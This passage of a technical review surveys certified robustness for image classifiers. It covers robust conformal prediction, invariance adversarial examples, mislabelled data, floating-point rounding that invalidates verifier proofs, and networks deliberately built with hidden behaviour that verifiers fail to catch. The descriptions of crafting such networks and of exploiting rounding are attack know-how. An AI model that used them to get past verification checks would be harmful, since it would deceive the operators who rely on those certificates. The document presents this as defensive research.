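| VRCP-I | 98.6%, 4.5 labels | 97.1%, 22.5 labels | 95.8%, 72.5 labels |
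| VRCP-C | 99.5%, 5.0 labels | 98.3%, 23.7 labels | 96.5%, 77.8 labels |

Each cell gives the share of sets that contained the true label and the average set size. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes RSCP+ as a corrected form of the smoothing method that Gendler and colleagues introduced in 2022. The correction accounts for sampling error, but here it made every set contain every class. PTT transforms the nonconformity values to make the sets smaller.

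VRCP's sets are smaller than those of the smoothing methods, but they contain the true label much more often than the target rate, which suggests that the bounds are loose. The attacks lowered ordinary coverage by only one or two percentage points, whereas VRCP-I more than doubled the average set size on CIFAR-10. The networks were not adversarially trained, and Jeary and colleagues expect such training to tighten the bounds.

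### Faster methods and larger datasets

*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) avoids running a verifier by using networks in which no class score can change by more than the distance the input moves. Each score is converted to a nonconformity value with a sigmoid whose steepness depends on a setting T. If the input moves by at most ε, this value changes by at most ε/(4T). For ε = 0.02 and T = 0.1, the program only has to add 0.05 to the threshold.

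On ImageNet, with ε = 0.02 and a target of 90%, the method returned an average of 111 of the 1,000 labels, and the set contained the true label 97.4% of the time. It took 0.012 seconds per image. CAS, a smoothing method with 1,024 samples, took 7.92 seconds per image and returned all 1,000 labels. A set of 111 labels is too large for most purposes, and the guarantee covers only changes limited by overall distance, not changes limited separately at each pixel.

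Massena and colleagues also offer a method that keeps the smaller ordinary sets and uses further labelled examples to bound how far coverage could fall under attack, for every ε at once. They found a mistake in the proof of a similar guarantee from earlier work.

Smoothing methods have also become faster. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) introduced BinCP, which reduced the number of noisy copies per input from about 10,000 to, for example, 150 for CIFAR-10. In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) presented a later method, RCP1, that needs only one noisy copy per input.

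RCP1 adds noise once to each calibration example and each new input, then calibrates to a higher rate than the user wants. The formula for smoothed frequencies gives this rate:

calibration rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(target rate) + r/σ),

where r is the largest distance an attacker can move the input. For a target of 90%, r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the rate is 96.3%. On ImageNet, RCP1's sets were similar in size to those of BinCP with 64 to 128 samples. With a large image model, processing 5,000 images took under three minutes, compared with almost six hours for BinCP with 128 samples.

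RCP1 also returned smaller sets than VRCP and the method of Massena and colleagues in a CIFAR-10 test at small distances, but it used a large pretrained model, which may explain some of the difference. Under attack, its guarantee holds only on average over the random noise, so an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break it. Its sets also vary more from run to run than BinCP's.

In some applications, a system can instead use a representation of its input that an attacker's permitted changes do not alter. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) applies this approach to traffic in systems that detect attacks on computer networks. The nonconformity then cannot change, so the guarantee needs no allowance for the attack.

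The 2026 paper by Zargarbashi and colleagues uses a related conformal method to decide when to abstain. It replaces a certificate that takes a lot of computation with a quick test, such as a confidence threshold, and sets the threshold using unlabelled examples. The aim is to limit how often the system approves a label that an attack has changed.

On ImageNet, with changes of up to 0.14 and a limit of 5%, the single-run test approved 56.11% of inputs. Ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% with 1,950 runs of the network per input. Using smoothing only when the single-run test failed raised the approved share to 72.35%, with an average of 779 runs. Each method used another 50 runs to choose the label. The 5% limit is an average over all inputs, including those on which the system abstains. If the single-run test still approved 56.11% of inputs under attack, up to 8.9% of the approved labels could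 be ones that the attack had changed.

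## Can a certified label still be wrong?

A certified label can be wrong, because a certificate proves only that the prediction stays the same throughout the uncertainty set. In an extreme case, a network labels every image "cat", so a verifier could certify every image at any ε. In a test with ten equally common classes, 90% of those certified labels would be wrong.

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a critique of how researchers present certified robustness, gives a similar example for randomized smoothing. Its classifier returns one fixed class for 75% of the noisy copies of any input. With σ = 0.5, the usual formula certifies that class with a radius of 0.34 for every input, whatever its true class.

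Testers can find such errors by comparing certified labels with the recorded ones. That comparison isn't possible once the system is in use, so users have to judge from earlier tests how often certified labels are right.

Certified labels go wrong in three ways:

- The network misclassifies the original input and makes the same mistake throughout the set.
- The network classifies the original input correctly, but the set also contains inputs that belong to another class.
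- The recorded label is mistaken, or the input fits several labels, so a test compares the prediction with the wrong answer.

Certified accuracy excludes mistakes on the original input, but it doesn't detect the other two problems.

### When the received input is already wrong

An attacker can produce an input whose certified label is wrong. Suppose the input is a single number, and both the true class and the predicted class are A above zero and B below it. The attacker changes an input of 0.3, which belongs to A, to −0.5. If the original class still counts as the right answer, the label B is wrong. A verifier with ε = 0.4 will still certify B, because every number from −0.9 to −0.1 gets that label.

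The attacker in this example moved the input by 0.8, twice the distance that the certificate covers. If no attacker could move it by more than 0.4, the original must have been between −0.9 and −0.1, and the classifier would have labelled it B as well. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove in general that if the label of a received input is certified within ε, no change of up to ε can have altered that label. They conclude that the input is "not an adversarial example". Its label may still be wrong, because the network may have misclassified the original too.

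### Images that change class within the set

The verdicts in a test assume that the true label is the same throughout the uncertainty set. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this assumption on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. They looked for small changes to an image that make people see a different digit while a network keeps its original answer, and they call the results invariance adversarial examples. The more familiar kind, which they call sensitivity adversarial examples, changes the network's answer while the true class stays the same.

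The researchers made the altered images without using any network. For each of 100 random test images, a program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits, and searched for a result close to the test image. It then changed the value of every pixel in the test image towards that target by at most ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand, using an editor that enforced the same limit.

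Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a label other than the original.

| Alteration | Share of images that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Automatic, ε = 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, ε = 0.3 | 26% |
| Automatic, ε = 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ε = 0.4 | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that other researchers had published in 2019 and that had a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. It returned the original label for 96% of the 100 automatically altered images, but its labels matched the people's on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the images altered by hand, its labels matched the people's 12% of the time.

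These figures are almost entirely determined by the images. People relabelled 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones, so a network that never changes its answer can be right on at most 63% of the automatic images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof of 87% certified accuracy is still valid because it concerns the original labels, but it doesn't guarantee that the network gives the right answer on 87% of images under attack.

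The handmade images show what a deliberate attacker could do, but most random changes of the same size would leave the digit readable. The limit is also very large: with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.4, an attacker can brighten a black pixel to 0.4 and darken a white one to 0.6. A person may then read new grey strokes as part of the digit, while a program that rounds each pixel to black or white recovers the original image. At ε = 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no network could be certified correct on images of two different digits.

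### The trade-off between sensitivity and invariance

For any image, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives it another true class. If ε is larger than ε*, a network certified correct on that image must mislabel some other image in the set. If ε is smaller, the certified label is correct throughout the set, but the certificate does not cover larger harmless changes, and the network may still be too sensitive to those.

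No single ε avoids both problems if some harmless changes are larger than some harmful ones. This is common in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch altered in two ways, with changes of equal overall size. One change replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds faint noise that nobody would notice.

They also found that training for robustness made networks worse at recognising real changes of class. The table shows how often four networks matched people's labels on the automatically generated images that people had relabelled. ABS and Binary-ABS are classifiers designed to resist attacks.

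| Network | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training at ε = 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| ABS | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 0% | 8% |

The two columns use different images, so they do not show that larger changes are easier for networks. Within each column, the ordinary network did best. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks at different values of ε, those with higher ε agreed with people less. Even networks trained for changes below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary one on these larger alterations. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported that robust networks were more vulnerable to this kind of error.

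A simple example shows how a network can be too robust and still score well in tests. Suppose the true class z is either −1 or 1, and each input contains two numbers. The first is always z/2 and defines the true class. The second equals z for 99% of the examples in the dataset but has little to do with the class outside the dataset. A classifier that uses only the sign of the second number has a certified accuracy of 99% at ε = 0.99. Yet an attacker can change the true class by moving the first number slightly more than 0.5, and the classifier's label will stay the same.

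The number of bright pixels may play a similar role in MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues note that it is fairly predictive of the digit 8 there, though presumably not in handwriting generally. They tried to stop networks from relying on such features by rotating and shifting the training images. This improved agreement with people, but networks trained to resist large changes still agreed with people less than an ordinary network did.

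### Would a smaller set solve the problem?

An obvious objection is that ε = 0.4 is too large. Tests on CIFAR-10 photographs usually use 2/255 or 8/255 (0.008 or 0.031). These limits are well below the 25/255 that reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images in work cited by Tramèr and colleagues.

Later evidence suggests that 8/255 is still too large for some images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that withstood AutoAttack on 74% of images at this limit. They showed people attacked images that the network had misclassified. From this small study, they estimate that people would score only about 90% on attacked images, because roughly 10% no longer fit their original labels. They project that network accuracy will level off at a similar figure as networks grow.

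If the estimate is right, a network that always gave the true class could not reach a certified accuracy of 100% at 8/255. The best certified networks reach only 35% to 40%, so other problems currently limit them. The 10% estimate of how many images can change class may also be too low. Bartoldson and colleagues examined only alterations that had fooled the network, so they missed invariance errors, in which the true class changes but the network's answer stays the same.

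Researchers sometimes justify their ε by checking that differently labelled examples in a dataset are far apart. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within ε. Their proof assumes that differently labelled examples are at least 2ε apart and that the true label is constant within ε of every original input. They consider the second assumption feasible because of the first.

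The MNIST network shows that a certified label can be wrong even when the dataset's examples of different classes are far apart. If the network is certified correct at ε = 0.4 on two images of different digits, some pixel must differ by more than 0.8 between them. Otherwise the image halfway between them would be within 0.4 of both, and the network would have to give it two labels. These images therefore meet the distance condition, but people could still turn most test images into another digit by changing each pixel by at most 0.4. Measuring distances between the dataset's examples could not reveal the altered images because they were not in the dataset.

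### Would a better-shaped set solve it?

A set could instead include large harmless changes and exclude small harmful ones. Tramèr and colleagues argue that building a distance that does this perfectly is as hard as building a perfect classifier. They define a distance as matching human judgement if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class.

Given such a distance, a program can store one labelled example of each class and give any new input the label of the nearest example. That label is always right because the example of the correct class is always the nearest. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, a program can define the distance between two inputs as 0 if they have the same label and 1 otherwise.

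A certificate can be useful without covering every harmless change. A set around one photograph of a cat can leave out other cat photographs, as long as it contains no dogs, and a small enough ε achieves that for any clear image. The argument rules out an easy way to cover every harmless change, but it doesn't rule out these incomplete sets, which still prevent invariance errors inside the certificate.

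Several approaches try to include more harmless changes:

- *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) measures the size of a change differently for each image and direction, so that harmful changes count as larger than harmless ones. It objects to simply reducing ε because that also excludes harmless changes.
- *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes certificates for text that use IBP to cover every replacement of words from a declared list of synonyms.
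- Mangal and colleagues point to work that certifies rotations by putting limits on the angle instead of the pixels.
- *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) certifies labels over changes of colour, style, texture and background, which it defines through text prompts.

With each approach, someone still has to decide which changes preserve the class. This is fairly easy for rotations, although a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9. It is harder for changes of style, which *Semantic Robustness Certification* acknowledges have no standard quantitative ground truth. Mangal and colleagues warn against using a second network to judge similarity, because an attacker may be able to fool both at once.

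Some errors occur without any change to the input. *SoK* gives the example of a real photograph presented as evidence of a different event. The pixels are unchanged, so the deception cannot be described as a set of altered images.

### Robust networks and human judgement

More recent work compares robust networks with people on images other than slightly altered photographs. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two classifiers' answers, with ten judging each picture.

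Each of the four classifiers in the study matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' result is less bad than it sounds, because the two classifiers in each comparison always gave different answers and people had to pick one of them, so the average had to be about 50%.

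The results for 17 other robust classifiers are more informative because these networks played no part in making the pictures. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. None of these networks was certified, and the pictures were chosen to be divisive. Still, the gap suggests that robustness to small changes doesn't make a network's boundaries between classes match people's.

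*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large input changes that leave a network's answer the same. It treats whether robustness to small changes helps against such errors as an open question. On MNIST, at least, that robustness made them more common.

### Ambiguous and mistaken labels

Some handwritten digits could be read as either a 1 or a 7, and a test that accepts only one answer will count the other as an error. In a 2025 workshop paper, *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues propose that an expert list every acceptable label for an image. They then treat a verifier's counterexample as a genuine error only if the network's answer is not acceptable for the altered image, and otherwise call it a false positive.

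Experts can't label thousands of counterexamples, so the study used groups of other networks to label them. For MNIST, a label was acceptable if at least three of nine networks predicted it, and for CIFAR-10 if at least four of thirteen did. The researchers then ran α,β-CROWN and checked some of the results by hand.

| One network for each dataset, ε = 0.03 | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples found | 695 | 615 |
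| False positives according to the other networks | 48 (6.9%) | 12 (2.0%) |
| False positives after checking by hand | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The percentages come from the paper's counts, although its text gives 12.86% for the manual MNIST check. The other networks missed more than half of the false positives in both datasets. They also classed 48 MNIST counterexamples as false positives, but 13 of these were genuine errors.

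Afzal and colleagues also changed the property to be proved. The network's answer may now vary within the set, as long as it is always one of the labels that the group of networks accepts for the original image. The certificate then covers a group of labels, just as a decision to brake can cover both a truck and a bus. For the MNIST network in the table, this change raised the number of images with a proof only slightly, from 294 to 307 out of 993.

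The new property still assumes that the acceptable labels are the same throughout the set. If the original is clearly a 0 but the altered image could also be a 6, an answer of 6 still counts as an error. If the original could be a 1 or a 7 and the altered image is clearly a 1, an answer of 7 counts as correct. Accepting several labels reduces false alarms about ambiguous originals, but it doesn't prevent invariance errors.

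If an image's recorded label is mistaken, the test may count a correct network as certified wrong, meaning that it provably never gives the recorded label, or an incorrect network as certified correct. Each mistake affects one image, so if 1% of the labels are wrong, correcting them can change certified accuracy by at most one percentage point. That is smaller than most gaps between certified and ordinary accuracy, but larger than the average improvement of 0.37 points reported for one of the newest training methods.

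### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They mainly object that users cannot tell a clean input from an attacked one by its certificate, because both can be certified. They worry that users will read "certified" as a general guarantee and neglect other protections, which would make certification "security theater".

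They also list attacks that the usual certificates don't cover, such as rotating an image, planting a hidden weakness during training or stealing the model. Even for small pixel changes, the certified radius is often too small to rule out alterations that people can't see. Certificates can also help an attacker who has access to them, because they show where no successful alteration exists and so narrow the search. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

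The best reply comes from the earlier paper by Mangal and colleagues, which treats robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement for security, not a complete defence. Without certificates, a defence that withstands every known attack may fail against the next one. A certificate rules out all attacks within its set, including those nobody has invented yet. If true labels are constant within the set, certified accuracy is also a lower bound on the system's expected accuracy under any such attack, apart from sampling error in the test.

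Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but they think the false sense of security is likely to outweigh it. They support this claim about user behavior by comparing certificates with privacy guarantees, which companies can use as advertising, but they give no evidence about people who use certified classifiers.

The two papers disagree more directly about how to treat a missing certificate. Cullen and colleagues consider it the only reliable information that current methods give a user. Mangal and colleagues point out that a failed check guarantees nothing. The evidence on loose bounds supports Mangal and colleagues, so a missing certificate is at most a reason for caution.

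A successful check establishes that no change within the set alters the label. How much protection this gives depends on whether the attacker is confined to that set. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction is safe from such changes if the attacker's limit is known, but in most applications nobody can enforce a limit on how much each pixel may change.

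## Can the computed ranges themselves be wrong?

The computed ranges can miss a score that the running classifier produces, even if the verifier's method is mathematically correct. Verifiers usually treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but the computer running the network rounds the result of almost every step. Verifiers can also have bugs.

### How rounding changes a score

Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each value with a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, and double precision keeps 53. When an exact result needs more, the computer rounds it to a value it can store.

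Single precision can store every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, but not the next one. Suppose a program computes

2^24 + 1 − 2^24

from left to right in single precision. The first sum rounds back to 2^24, so the answer is 0. In double precision the answer is 1, which is correct. The order matters as well, since 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 even in single precision.

A difference like this can change the label. Suppose A's score is the first sum above and B's score is always 0.5. Under the formula, A beats B by 0.5, but a single-precision program that adds from left to right gives A a score of 0 and returns B.

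The numbers in an ordinary network are presumably much less extreme, so rounding should matter only when the margin is tiny. Neighbouring single-precision numbers near 10 are about 0.000001 apart. Rounding two exact scores once can make them equal but can't reverse their order. But each score comes from thousands of rounded steps, so the program can return the wrong class if the combined rounding error exceeds the margin.

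### Rounding outwards

IBP can allow for rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In the example, the range for 2^24 + 1 in single precision is then [2^24, 2^24 + 2], and subtracting 2^24 leaves [0, 2]. This range contains both the exact answer, 1, and the program's answer, 0. With ordinary rounding, both bounds would be 0 and the range would exclude the exact answer.

Many verifiers did not take this precaution in 2020, when *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* showed that omitting it can invalidate a certificate. Jia and Rinard (2020) adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, without building in any weakness, and then looked for false certificates from MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming.

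They first dimmed an image until the verifier could only just certify it, then used the verifier to find an input in the uncertainty set with nearly the smallest margin. Finally, they randomly changed that input's pixels by up to 0.0000002 until the running network returned a different label. They found such inputs for five different ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, a widely used software library.

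Rounding caused these errors. When Jia and Rinard changed one pixel by up to a millionth, the scores jumped irregularly even though no ReLU switched on or off. The network's formula is linear when no ReLU switches, so exact scores would have changed smoothly.

All these inputs lie at the edge of what the verifier could certify. A verifier could reject them by requiring every margin to exceed a small positive number, but this gives a guarantee only if that number is larger than the total rounding error. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend modelling the rounding in both the verifier and the running network. They also suggest quantized networks, which can calculate in whole numbers. Sums of whole numbers are exact in any order, as long as they don't exceed the largest number the computer can store.

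### A sound range for a different calculation

Outward rounding protects the running system only if the verifier's calculation matches the program's. Three ways of bounding the earlier sum show the problem.

| Verifier's calculation, with outward rounding | Range | Contains the exact answer, 1? | Contains the program's answer, 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 | [0, 2] | Yes | Yes |
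| Double precision, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 | [1, 1] | Yes | No |
| Single precision, 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 | [1, 1] | Yes | No |

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the formula's result, and practically sound if it bounds every result the deployed program can return. All three calculations in the table are theoretically sound for this sum, but only the one in the top row is practically sound for this program.

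They prove that IBP with outward rounding always bounds the formula's exact value. It also bounds the program's output if IBP and the program use the same precision, rounding rule and order of operations. But if the program may add numbers in any order, IBP follows only one valid order, and for some sums its range misses a result that the program can return. CROWN and zonotopes have the same weakness because they reduce to interval calculations for a sum of constants.

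In practice, the order of the additions is often unknown. It can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together, and a graphics processor may change it from one run to the next. A program can add ten numbers in 34,459,425 different ways. Szász and colleagues show that neither adding them in decreasing order nor adding them in decreasing order of absolute value always gives the lowest result. They suspect that finding the lowest or highest result is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method is fast in every case.

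A verifier doesn't need the exact extremes to be sound, though. A standard result in numerical analysis bounds the error for every order at once. If a program adds n numbers in single precision and rounds each result to the nearest storable number, then, unless a result becomes too large to store,

error ≤ (n − 1) × 2^−24 × (sum of the numbers' absolute values).

For 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, the limit is about 4, so the range [−3, 5], widened very slightly, would cover every order of addition. The method gives wide ranges when large numbers cancel, so a verifier using it might certify fewer labels. It also covers only additions at a known precision. Some fast ways of computing convolutions do more than reorder the additions, so they need their own error bounds.

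### Networks built to mislead verifiers

Szász and colleagues also tested whether existing verifiers would miss deliberately hidden behaviour. They modified a network that reads handwritten digits so that it worked normally under some numerical conditions and gave wrong labels under others. Its accuracy was 98.11% in normal operation and 0.11% when the hidden behaviour was active.

The behavior of one kind of modified network depended on numerical precision. The behavior of three other kinds depended on the order of operations, and each was harder for verifiers than the last. The researchers ran these three kinds in all eight combinations of two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They then tested ten verifier configurations on the networks with 100 images. A configuration passed only if it certified none of the images.

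| What activates the hidden behaviour | Settings in which it appeared | Verifier configurations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | One of two precisions | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easiest network | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder network | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest network | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Every configuration failed on at least the same two networks. The precision failure is more worrying because the wrong labels appeared as soon as the network ran at the other precision. For the hardest order-dependent network, the verifiers missed a result that is possible in principle but that none of the eight settings produced.

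Small changes in how a network is run could trigger the hidden behaviour. On a graphics processor with PyTorch, the easiest order-dependent network was 98.11% accurate when it processed images ten at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time.

The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary networks fail, because the researchers designed these networks to exploit rounding. An attacker would need to supply or alter the network and know something about where it will run. Such an attack could happen if a company accepts a network from an untrusted supplier because a verifier has certified it.

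Szász and colleagues explain what a practically sound verifier could rely on, though they don't offer one. If the order of operations is fixed, bound propagation can follow it exactly, using the same precision and rounding rules. The certificate would then apply only to that way of running the network. A new processor, a software update or a different batch size could change the order, so the operator would have to check the certificate again.

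### What is known about ordinary networks

None of these experiments measured how often rounding changes a certified label when nobody has searched for a bad input or altered the network. The annual verification competition provides some indirect evidence, because Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 tools both with and without a tolerance of one millionth for counterexamples.

One competitor, SobolBox, bases its proofs on sampling, so they are not meant to be sound. The other six tools had 6,432 proofs in the main track that counted as correct without the tolerance, and 51 of those (0.8%) counted as wrong with it.

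The 51 proofs may still be correct. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance changes the claim, so one tool can correctly prove the original claim while another finds a counterexample only to the relaxed one. The figure suggests that differences of about a millionth seldom determine a verdict, but it may not apply to ordinary images because many of the benchmarks contain no images.

In 2026 the organisers checked every counterexample with fixed versions of the software, which made the verdicts reproducible. But the reference program also rounds its results, so a counterexample very close to the boundary could fail in that program and succeed in another.

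### Testing verifiers for bugs

A bug can make a range wrong even for the exact formula. Competitions usually detect such errors when one tool reports a proof and another finds a counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false proof can go unnoticed. In 2023, for example, a tool called Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a vision-transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. The organisers later found that the results were unsound.

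*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training networks with planted counterexamples. The training makes the network mislabel each planted input by a small margin. It also makes the network resist attacks elsewhere in the uncertainty set, so that the planted inputs are hard to find. The benchmark keeps only the counterexamples that AutoAttack and a long projected gradient descent search with 1,000 restarts failed to find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples across 26 small networks, and any proof of robustness for a problem that contains one must be false.

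The test covered four verifiers, with two of them run using different ways of splitting the problem and another run in two versions. The table lists the networks on which a verifier returned at least one false result.

| Verifier | Networks affected | False proofs on those networks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting activations | 2 with average pooling | 10 of 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | The same 2 | 7 of 10 |
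| NeuralSAT, splitting activations | The same 2 | 10 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | The same 2 | 4 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 1 with tanh, 2 vision transformers | 29 of 30 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, although neither could run the vision transformers.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. Average pooling replaces each small window of values with its average, and the library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library computed wrong bounds without giving a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between these two verifiers was therefore weak evidence that either was right. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect a problem in how it interacts with an outside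 solver.

Passing SoundnessBench doesn't prove that a verifier is sound. Its 26 networks have at most 75 input values each, and no verifier made a false claim on 21 of them. A tool that runs out of time on every problem also passes. The benchmark can reveal bugs only in the operations its networks use, and it doesn't test whether a proof still holds on different hardware.

Other tests cover some of these gaps:

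- SAT ReLU, another competition benchmark, turns 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks. Half have a counterexample and half do not, so the benchmark can detect both false proofs and false claims that a counterexample exists.
- ACT, a tool in the 2026 competition, runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the results lie inside the computed ranges. One result outside a range reveals an error, but any number of results inside cannot prove the range sound.

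The competition's own error counts are harder to interpret because they combine false proofs with invalid counterexamples, and only a false proof can certify a label that may change. In the main track in 2026, α,β-CROWN had one answer in the category "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE means counterexample. NeuralSAT had 94, and a new tool, Agate, had 955. Agate's developer says that a late bug produced invalid counterexamples, so its total is weak evidence of false certificates.

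### Certificates that a computer can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a proof is harder because the proof covers every input in the set. A verifier can help by producing a certificate, which is a record of its proof that a separate program can check. The 2025 and 2026 competition reports describe requiring such certificates as a long-term goal.

TorchLean, the framework George and colleagues built in the Lean proof language, checks certificates from outside verifiers. It represents a network as a graph of operations with precise mathematical definitions, then checks the claimed bounds against that graph. Users therefore don't have to trust the whole outside verifier. For example, if the checker defines average pooling correctly, it should reject bounds based on the wrong window movement.

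The shared graph also addresses errors from exporting a network from one program to another. The exported version may handle image edges or preprocessing differently, so a verifier can produce a valid certificate for a network that differs from the one in use. TorchLean runs and checks a model using the same graph, so the operations it supports don't need this conversion.

In TorchLean, the same graph can represent calculations with real numbers, single-precision numbers or intervals, and proofs can use a model of rounding. This matters because a certificate about real numbers cannot rule out behaviour caused only by rounding.

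TorchLean can use graphics processors, but George and colleagues treat that code as an outside component that Lean has not proved correct. A checked certificate therefore doesn't prove that a graphics processor performs the operations exactly as the graph defines them. Checking can also reduce the number of labels certified. In the earlier experiment with 30 digit problems, the method that reported the most proofs ran outside Lean.
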